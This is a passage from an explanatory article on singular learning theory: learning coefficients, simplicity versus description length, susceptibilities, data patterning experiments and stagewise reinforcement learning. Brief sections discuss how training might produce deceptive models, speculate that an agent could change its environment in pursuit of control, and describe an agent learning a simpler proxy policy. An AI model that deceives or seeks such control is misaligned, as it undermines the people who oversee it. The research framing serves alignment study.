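With lists of intermediate length, the transformer first came to behave like ridge regression and then moved towards memorising. Its loss on new tasks fell and later rose. Other researchers had already noticed this, and Carroll and colleagues offered an explanation. The estimated LLC was lower for the ridge-like solution than for the memorising one, so training went from a simpler, less accurate solution to a more complex, more accurate one. The posterior would shift in the same way as the number of examples grew.

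This supports the idea of a trade-off between loss and complexity that shifts during training, but not the idea that the simpler solution is the dangerous one. Here the simpler solution was the one that worked on new tasks, and further training removed it.

### Simple does not mean short

"Simple" has so far meant having a low LLC, which many people would take to mean having a short description. Alignment researchers such as Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger had used ideas about short programs to reason about what training might produce, including deceptive models. Critics such as Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied that these accounts were overstated. Murfet told AXRP that he saw merit on both sides but thought one step in the reasoning was wrong. In *Simple versus Short*, Murfet (2024) wrote that the Bayesian preference for simplicity is not just a preference for short descriptions.

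His example uses a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads a program from a tape and runs it. Each time the machine reads a symbol of the program, it has a small probability h of misreading it. These probabilities can vary continuously, so the programs are points in a continuous parameter space with a loss and an LLC.

Suppose misreading a certain symbol once spoils the output. The output is then wrong with a probability proportional to h. The loss in this set-up grows with the square of that probability, as h², so the symbol adds 1/2 to the LLC if its effect is independent of the other symbols. If the program can recover from one misreading but not two, the probability is proportional to h² and the loss to h⁴, so the symbol adds at most 1/4.

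A longer program can therefore be simpler. Suppose a program has ten symbols, each of which matters independently, and an LLC of 5. Running it three times and taking a majority vote protects those symbols. If the voting takes four more symbols, all unprotected, the new program has fourteen symbols but an LLC of at most 10 × 1/4 + 4 × 1/2 = 4.5. Other things being equal, the posterior will eventually give the longer program more weight.

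No one knows whether neural networks have a similar preference. *Simple versus Short* suggests that the "backup heads" found in transformers, which take over when another attention head is disabled, may be a sign that they do. Murfet also speculates that an agent might change its environment so that its mistakes matter less, because a simpler policy would then be enough. That would link simplicity to the pursuit of control, but he offers it only as a question to investigate.

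Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, worked out the mathematics, building on the derivatives of Turing machines that Murfet had studied with Clift. For each symbol i of a program and each input x, they count the ways in which misreading that symbol once makes the output wrong. Call this number gᵢ(x). They prove that the second derivatives of H, a function with the same local geometry as the loss, are

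∂²H / ∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = 2 × the average over inputs of gᵢ(x)·gⱼ(x).

If the program recovers from every single misreading, all the counts are zero and the loss is flat to second order. If a program uses separate instructions for two kinds of input, a symbol from one set and a symbol from the other never both affect the same input. The product of their effects is therefore always zero, and the geometry reflects this separation.

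Two programs with identical outputs can therefore have different geometry, and the posterior can favour one of them. Murfet and Troiani call this view structural Bayesianism. It gives the alignment argument an exact case in which learning can depend on differences that no test of the outputs would reveal. But the proofs concern noisy Turing machines. Nobody has a general definition of a program's "internal structure", so the claim that geometry reflects it rests on worked examples.

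### Testing the link with compression

Short descriptions and the LLC are still related. Einar Urdshals, Lau and colleagues studied the connection in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), a project that Murfet led. Lau developed the theory and Urdshals ran the experiments.

In the theory, a sender transmits n data points by first describing a model and then using it to encode the data. The paper proves that a code exists whose excess length over encoding with the true distribution is λ·log n plus smaller terms. The λ·log n term is the length needed to specify the parameters precisely enough to land in the low-loss region. The proof assumes that the data points are independent and that the model can reproduce the true distribution exactly, and language models satisfy neither assumption.

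The experiments used Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. Urdshals and colleagues took models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and rounded each model's weights to a limited number of evenly spaced values. They then looked for the smallest number of values that kept the rise in loss below 0.5, the point where their curves bent sharply. A model that needs more values is harder to compress.

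Over a large part of training, the number of values rose linearly with the estimated LLC, with an R² of 0.98 for each model shown, where 1 is a perfect fit. Other loss thresholds gave similar results. This relationship is a valuable check on the LLC estimates because rounding the weights does not depend on the sampler.

The experiment is weaker evidence than the figure suggests. Both quantities rise during training, and any two quantities that rise steadily will be correlated. The fits also leave out some checkpoints. The paper's informal argument predicts a straight line for the number of bits per weight, which is the logarithm of the number of values, but the reported fit uses the number of values. The experiment supports a close link between the LLC and compressibility more than it supports the exact formula.

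Later theoretical work has linked the two kinds of simplicity more closely. The Solomonoff distribution assigns a probability to a string of data by adding up the weights of all the programs that could produce it, giving shorter programs more weight. In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) observe that some of these programs imitate a Bayesian learner by picking parameters at random and generating data from them. For a broad class of models, they build a single such program whose probabilities match the Bayesian ones to within a factor of about 5. Under Watanabe's conditions, the code length that the Solomonoff distribution gives the data is then at most n·Lₙ(w₀) + λ·log n plus smaller terms, where w₀ is the best parameter. This is only an upper bound, because another program may describe the data more briefly.

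### Skalse's criticism

None of this shows that a solution with a low LLC will behave well on new data. Skalse (2023) had already made this point in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. Skalse argued that networks generalise because they are biased towards functions that are simple in the ordinary sense, and that the real puzzle is where this bias comes from. In Skalse's view, SLT does not explain the bias, because the learning coefficient depends on how the parameters encode functions.

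For example, a line's slope can be written as 1 + w³, with w fitted to data. If the true slope is 1, the loss near the solution grows as w⁶ and the learning coefficient is 1/6. For any other slope, the coefficient is 1/2. A slope of 1 therefore counts as especially simple, but only because of how the slope was written. Skalse made the same kind of point with a polynomial model that satisfies SLT's assumptions but still generalises badly.

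In reply, Murfet did not dispute the mathematics but separated two questions. The first is how models with far more parameters than data can generalise at all. He thought SLT came close to answering this, apart from the gap between SGD and the posterior and some doubts about taking n to infinity. The second is why neural networks in particular do well on natural data. He agreed that SLT had no deep answer to this, which Kosoy also pointed out about a year later. He also accepted that some popular writing on SLT had led readers to think otherwise.

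He maintained that the theory had made the second question more precise. Researchers can now ask why networks trained on natural data have a low loss, learning coefficient and singular fluctuation. Skalse accepted that this was progress, but thought that studying how parameters map to functions would achieve more.

Murfet gave AXRP a more practical answer. If researchers know two solutions to a problem and can estimate which has the lower LLC, they can predict which one the posterior will concentrate on and test whether SGD finds the same one. He expects this to work best when the solutions are close together and training could lead to either. This is a reasonable programme, but it requires knowing the candidate solutions beforehand, and nobody yet knows what to measure to compare a deceptive model with an honest one.

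### Is theory needed, and is it within reach?

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer two opposing views. The first is that developers can keep aligning models by trial and error, since they needed almost no theory to make them capable. They reply with the history of steam engines. Engineers built the early ones by tinkering, but as they raised pressures and temperatures, accidents killed people, governments investigated, and making the engines safe came to require thermodynamics. The comparison shows that trial and error can stop being enough, but not that it will for AI. The precedent is also uncomfortable, because the theory came after the accidents.

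On AXRP, Murfet gave a more direct reason. He thinks deep learning succeeded because it was "in some sense, easy", and that success at an easy problem is little evidence of success at a different kind of problem. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that many optimists instead reason that the key to alignment is already in the data and developers only need to tap into it. Those optimists agree with Murfet that data matters most, but disagree with him about whether models will learn the patterns developers want deeply enough to last. Murfet said he would value theory less if the large companies' empirical work made real progress on the core problems while capabilities stalled.

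The opposite view is that nobody can understand large networks well enough, so effort should go into guardrails and policy. The paper answers that interpretability researchers have already found recognisable features inside large language models, and that larger models may be easier to interpret. This rebuts the claim that networks are wholly opaque, but finding features is far from predicting how a model will generalise. The paper also concedes that the level of understanding safety requires may be out of reach. Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty because a model's actions change the data it learns from, while most of SLT assumes independent examples from a fixed source.

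A theory of how data becomes structure could help people build more capable systems as well as safer ones. Murfet told AXRP that he had discussed this risk at length with colleagues at Timaeus and others, and remained very uncertain. For him, it depends on whether developers can build dangerous systems by scaling up current ones. If they can, extra theory adds little to the danger and may help with alignment. If they need a deep insight first, SLT could supply it, and the research might do harm.

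Murfet leaned towards the first possibility, and said the group favoured lines of work that seemed to help alignment more than capabilities. He said it would be "extremely embarrassing" to face disaster and then learn that a small number of people thinking hard for a few years could have prevented it. He would reconsider if progress stalled and theory looked likely to restart it. He acknowledged that the group had no systematic way to make this judgment, and that one theoretical breakthrough could make his answer look foolish within months.

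## 2025 to 2026: reading a model's structure and choosing data to shape it

If alignment works through data, developers need to know how a particular change in the data affects a particular part of a model. They can't learn this from the LLC alone, because it is a single number for a whole solution or component, and two attention heads with different functions can have the same LLC. In April 2025, soon after Murfet moved to Timaeus full time, he and three colleagues published a measurement that links changes in the data to parts of a model.

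### Susceptibilities

In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) borrowed the idea of susceptibility from physics. To learn about a material's internal structure, a physicist can apply a weak magnetic field and measure how much the material's magnetisation changes. The change relative to the strength of the field is the material's magnetic susceptibility. For a neural network, a small change in the training data plays the role of the field, and the response is measured in one component, such as an attention head.

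Let q be the original data distribution and q′ another one, such as computer code. Mix in a small share h of the new data:

q_h = (1 − h)·q + h·q′.

For a component C, let φ_C be the rise in loss when one moves only the weights in C away from their trained values. The susceptibility of C is the rate at which the average of φ_C over the posterior changes as h rises from zero, divided by nβ. This seems to require sampling again on the mixed data, but Baker and colleagues prove that

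susceptibility = −Cov(φ_C, L′ − L),

where L and L′ are the losses on the original and the new data, and the covariance is over the original posterior. The reason is that raising h takes probability away from parameters that do relatively badly on the new data. If those parameters also have a high φ_C, the average of φ_C falls. In practice, the researchers sample close to one trained model, and they can test many changes in the data without retraining it.

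The same formula works for a single token in its context, with the loss on that token in place of L′. Suppose the sampler visits two settings of a head's weights equally often. One is the trained setting, and the other raises the overall loss by 0.02 and the loss on the token by 0.10, a difference of 0.08. The covariance is 0.02 × 0.08 / 4 = 0.0004, so the susceptibility is −0.0004. Changing the head's weights raises the loss on this token more than average, which suggests that the head helps to predict it. Baker and colleagues call this effect expression. A positive susceptibility suggests suppression, meaning that the head makes the token less likely.

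A susceptibility is approximately proportional to the rate at which a component's LLC changes as the data shifts. This connects susceptibilities to Watanabe's theory of generalisation, although the connection still depends on the Bayesian posterior rather than SGD.

### Finding a known circuit

Baker and colleagues measured susceptibilities in the two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters that the group had already studied. They took 20,000 tokens from each data set and built a table for each layer, with a row for each token in its context and a column for each of the eight heads. Then they applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the rows vary most.

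Almost all the variation, 95% in the first layer and 99% in the second, was common to all the heads. Susceptibilities were broadly positive for word endings and negative for spaces and the starts of words. The paper takes this as a sign that the model has learned to divide text into words. Some of the uniformity across heads may come from the estimator, because one of its two terms is the same for every head apart from a scale factor.

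The next direction accounted for only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, but it separated the heads of the induction circuit from all the others. Those heads express repeated patterns, while the rest tend to suppress them. The same separation appeared in all four training runs. The authors already knew which heads belonged to the circuit, so this was a successful check of the method, not a discovery. In the heads they compared, susceptibilities had almost no correlation with the effects of ablation on individual tokens. Noisy susceptibilities would also produce a low correlation, but they would not separate the same circuit in all four runs.

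### The serpent and its fin

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed these measurements through training. Each token in its context has sixteen susceptibilities, one per head. They plotted this data with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together, and coloured each point by the kind of token. The plot for the finished model showed a long, striped shape that they named the rainbow serpent.

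Early in training the colours are mixed. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, while the induction circuit forms, repeated patterns gather along the serpent's belly and its body thickens. UMAP can distort distances, so the underlying numbers were also checked. The direction linked to the induction circuit accounted for 2.3% of the variation among repeated patterns at the start of this period and 6.4% at the end.

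They also found an unexpected fin on the serpent's back, made up of spaces that follow other spaces. The further out a point lies on the fin, the more spaces tend to come before it. They infer that the model has a structure for counting spaces, perhaps spread over many heads, but they cannot say how it works. The fin's prominence probably depends on how their software divides text into tokens.

All four training runs produced a similar serpent, even though the heads that performed functions such as induction differed between runs. This supports Murfet's view that the data, together with the architecture, determines much of a network's organisation. Because the runs all used the same data and architecture, comparing them cannot show which of the two matters more.

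### Modes

*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) defines patterns from the data alone, whereas the patterns discussed so far were categories that researchers chose, such as word endings. The definition starts with a table of probabilities that has a row for every context and a column for every possible next token. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique in linear algebra, splits this table into a sum of simple patterns, which Chen and Murfet call modes. Each mode pairs a profile of contexts with a profile of continuations and has a strength.

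For example, suppose there are two equally common kinds of full stop. A capitalised word follows the first kind 90% of the time, and a new line follows it 10% of the time. For the second kind, these figures are reversed. The table splits into an average of the two kinds and a contrast between them, and the contrast is 0.8 times as strong as the average. If the figures were 55% and 45%, the contrast would be 0.1 times as strong as the average.

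Chen and Murfet prove that, under certain assumptions about how a model responds to weak modes, modes below some threshold do not affect LLC estimates. The estimates then describe a simplified version of the data. This could explain why they seem reliable even when the trained parameters are not an exact minimum of the loss, which had been a weak point in the group's earlier measurements.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) shows that the susceptibilities of a token are a weighted sum of the model's responses to the modes, apart from a constant. The weights measure how much each mode explains why that token follows its context. Two different tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore have similar susceptibilities. Nobody can compute the modes of real language, because that would require the true probability of every continuation. Researchers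 instead look for clusters of tokens with similar susceptibilities and infer the modes from them.

### Clusters in Pythia

Gordon and colleagues looked for clusters in Pythia-14M, an open language model with 14 million parameters. They measured 780,000 tokens in context, linked each one to its nearest neighbours, and searched for groups with many links between members and few to other tokens. They found 510 clusters. A language model labelled the clusters, and the researchers reviewed the labels. They judged that a single theme described more than 90% of the members in most of a random sample of 30 clusters.

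The clusters depend on how a token is used as well as which token it is. An asterisk used for multiplication is in a different cluster from one that marks italics, and the letters h, u, y, o and w share a cluster when they are variables after a multiplication sign.

The paper compares the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, a common tool in mechanistic interpretability that breaks a network's internal activity into parts, only a few of which are active at once. Of the 510 clusters, 259 matched a feature in Pythia-70M, a larger model. This agreement between two different methods is evidence that the clusters are real, though a match required only that a feature be unusually active on a cluster's tokens.

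The clusters from Pythia-14M also held together when the researchers used susceptibilities from larger models, up to 1.4 billion parameters. But a new search in those models found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358, although larger models have presumably learned more patterns. Gordon and colleagues suggest this could be because sampling is harder in larger models, distances are noisier, or responses to many more modes blur the clusters together. The cause is not yet known, so it is unclear how well the method will work at larger scales.

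Murfet and his coauthors see this work as a complement to mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in that field usually start from a network's activity on a given input. A susceptibility instead measures how sensitive a component is to a change in the data. Components that respond together count as a structure, much as geneticists group genes that switch on together. This approach can reveal structures spread across the whole network, such as the spacing fin, but it does not explain how they work. Wang and colleagues suggest using circuit analysis for that, once susceptibilities have found a structure.

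### Choosing data to produce a structure

In January 2026, Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, turned the measurement around. If susceptibilities predict how a change in the data alters a model's structure, one can start from the structure one wants and work out the change in the data. Put the susceptibilities in a matrix χ, write dh for a small change in the weight of each training example, and write dμ for the resulting change in the measurements of structure. Then, up to a constant,

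dμ = χ·dh, and so dh = χ⁺·dμ.

Here χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest change in the data that produces the target. If a structure responds only weakly to the data, the change must be large. Some targets cannot be reached, because no reweighting of the available examples affects them.

The first experiment targeted the induction circuit. Wang and Murfet scored training tokens along the direction that separates this circuit from the other heads. They then trained new models of the same design, multiplying the loss on the tokens most typical of induction by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models with each multiplier.

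With a weight of 0, induction heads hardly formed. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and more strongly, and models with a weight of 4 often had three of them instead of the usual one or two. The reweighted models had a higher loss on the original data, and removing the induction tokens also disturbed the model's responses to several other patterns. The experiment mainly shows that the susceptibilities identified the right tokens, since a model would be expected to fail to learn a pattern when most examples of it are missing.

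In two simpler tests, researchers edited the training data by hand after looking at the serpent. When they shortened runs of spaces in the text, the spacing fin lost its shape. When they replaced half of the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50, a new fin appeared, arranged by the number of preceding brackets. These tests show that editing the data can remove or create such structures, but they do not test the equation.

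### Two rules for parentheses

In the strongest experiment, small transformers learn to judge whether a string of parentheses is correctly formed. The training data leaves out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order. A model can therefore score perfectly in training either by checking the nesting or by just counting the two kinds of parentheses. On the missing strings, a model that checks nesting has an accuracy near 1, while one that counts is near 0.

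Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so the posterior should favour the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet looked for examples that would raise one rule's LLC more than the other's. They measured the susceptibilities of 1,024 training strings in 30 existing models, then compared the three models closest to the nesting rule with the three closest to the counting rule. They found two kinds of string that stood out, and generated thousands more of each to replace some of the ordinary incorrect strings. Then they trained 100 models on each data set.

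| Training data | Predicted effect | Average accuracy on the missing strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| More strings that nest correctly except for two extra closing parentheses at the end | More counting | 0.004 |
| More strings whose counts differ by two | More nesting | 0.497 |

Both shifts went in the predicted direction. After near-misses for nesting were added, all 100 models learned to count. This is the more impressive result, because one might have expected those strings to teach a model to check nesting more carefully. Both rules already classify every added string correctly, so no test on the training data would have revealed the effect.

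Wang and Murfet also checked whether the LLC had changed as intended. The near-misses for nesting raised it in models that check nesting and left it almost unchanged in models that count, as predicted. The strings with nearly equal counts were supposed to raise it in models that count, but it fell in all the models, and most in those that check nesting. This second intervention therefore had its intended effect, but not through the predicted change in the LLC. They suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for an equation that assumes tiny changes.

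Murfet and his colleagues hope to use patterning to make unwanted solutions more complex, or to stop a model from developing any response to deceptive patterns in its data. Filtering the data may not be enough, because one such pattern can be spread over a great many examples. They describe both uses of patterning as prospects. Somebody would first have to identify the structure behind deception and show that it controls behaviour.

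### A test on physical data

In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, a group that does not include Murfet, applied the method to data other than language. They trained a 15-million-parameter transformer to generate 16-by-16 grids in which a connected path of occupied squares runs from bottom to top. Some of the training grids were sparse and others dense.

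The ordinary susceptibility mostly showed how well the model fitted each density. The researchers then restricted it to the squares that must be occupied for a path to exist, given what the model has already seen. This version suggested that sparse grids would make the paths easier to learn. They tested this by retraining the model, which learned to produce paths faster with more sparse grids and more slowly with more dense ones. Simpler measures, such as the loss or the size of its gradient, did not favor sparse grids as clearly.

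In another transformer, which simulates colliding particles, the susceptibility of the attention heads changed sign just as the model learned to handle collisions. The retraining result is better evidence, because the researchers used the measurement to make a prediction and then tested it. However, both systems are synthetic, and the researchers did not systematically study how the sampler's settings affect the results.

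### The distance to frontier models

All the retraining experiments used models with at most 15 million parameters. Baker and colleagues measured susceptibilities for every attention head of a model with 1.4 billion parameters, at a cost of about $5,000 for one checkpoint. They saw no practical obstacle to reaching 10 billion, which is still small by today's standards. Choosing a large model's data is much harder than measuring the model. The susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model once.

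Wang and Murfet expect measurement to take less computation relative to training as models grow, because the computation needed for training rises faster than that needed to measure a checkpoint. They also suggest training a second model to predict susceptibilities, or adjusting the data only during the short periods when a structure forms. They have not yet tested these ideas at scale.

### Agents that influence their own data

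Developers now train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, receives rewards and so produces its own training data. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend SLT to this case. They replace the loss with regret, the gap between the reward an agent expects to earn and the best it could achieve. The posterior then gives a policy, a rule for choosing actions, a probability proportional to

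φ(w) · exp(−nβ·Gₙ(w)),

where Gₙ estimates the regret from n recorded episodes.

Those episodes may come from older versions of the agent, so the estimate reweights them. If an old policy had a 10% chance of choosing the recorded actions and the new one has a 20% chance, the episode counts double. Elliott and colleagues prove a version of Watanabe's free energy formula for this posterior. The formula predicts that learning moves from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret.

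They tested this with an agent that looks for cheese on a grid. In about a third of episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. Early in training, the agent moved up and left at random. It then learned to head for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally to go straight to the cheese. At each change, regret fell sharply and the estimated LLC rose.

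The middle stage is a small example of the failure that worries Murfet. The agent had learned something close to "go to the corner", which was simpler than the intended policy and still earned a fair amount of reward. Further training corrected this, but stopping earlier would have left the wrong policy in place. The proof answers part of the objection that SLT requires independent examples from a fixed source, because it allows the episodes to come from different policies. However, it still assumes the episodes are independent, whereas in real training each new policy depends on earlier episodes.

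### From Timaeus to Resolution

In June 2026 Timaeus joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, to form Sequent (now Resolution). Rohan Hitchcock, who led the study of physical data while at the University of Melbourne and Australia's national science agency, now works at Resolution. SLT is one of several research approaches the organisation is pursuing, and it has said that all of them could fail.
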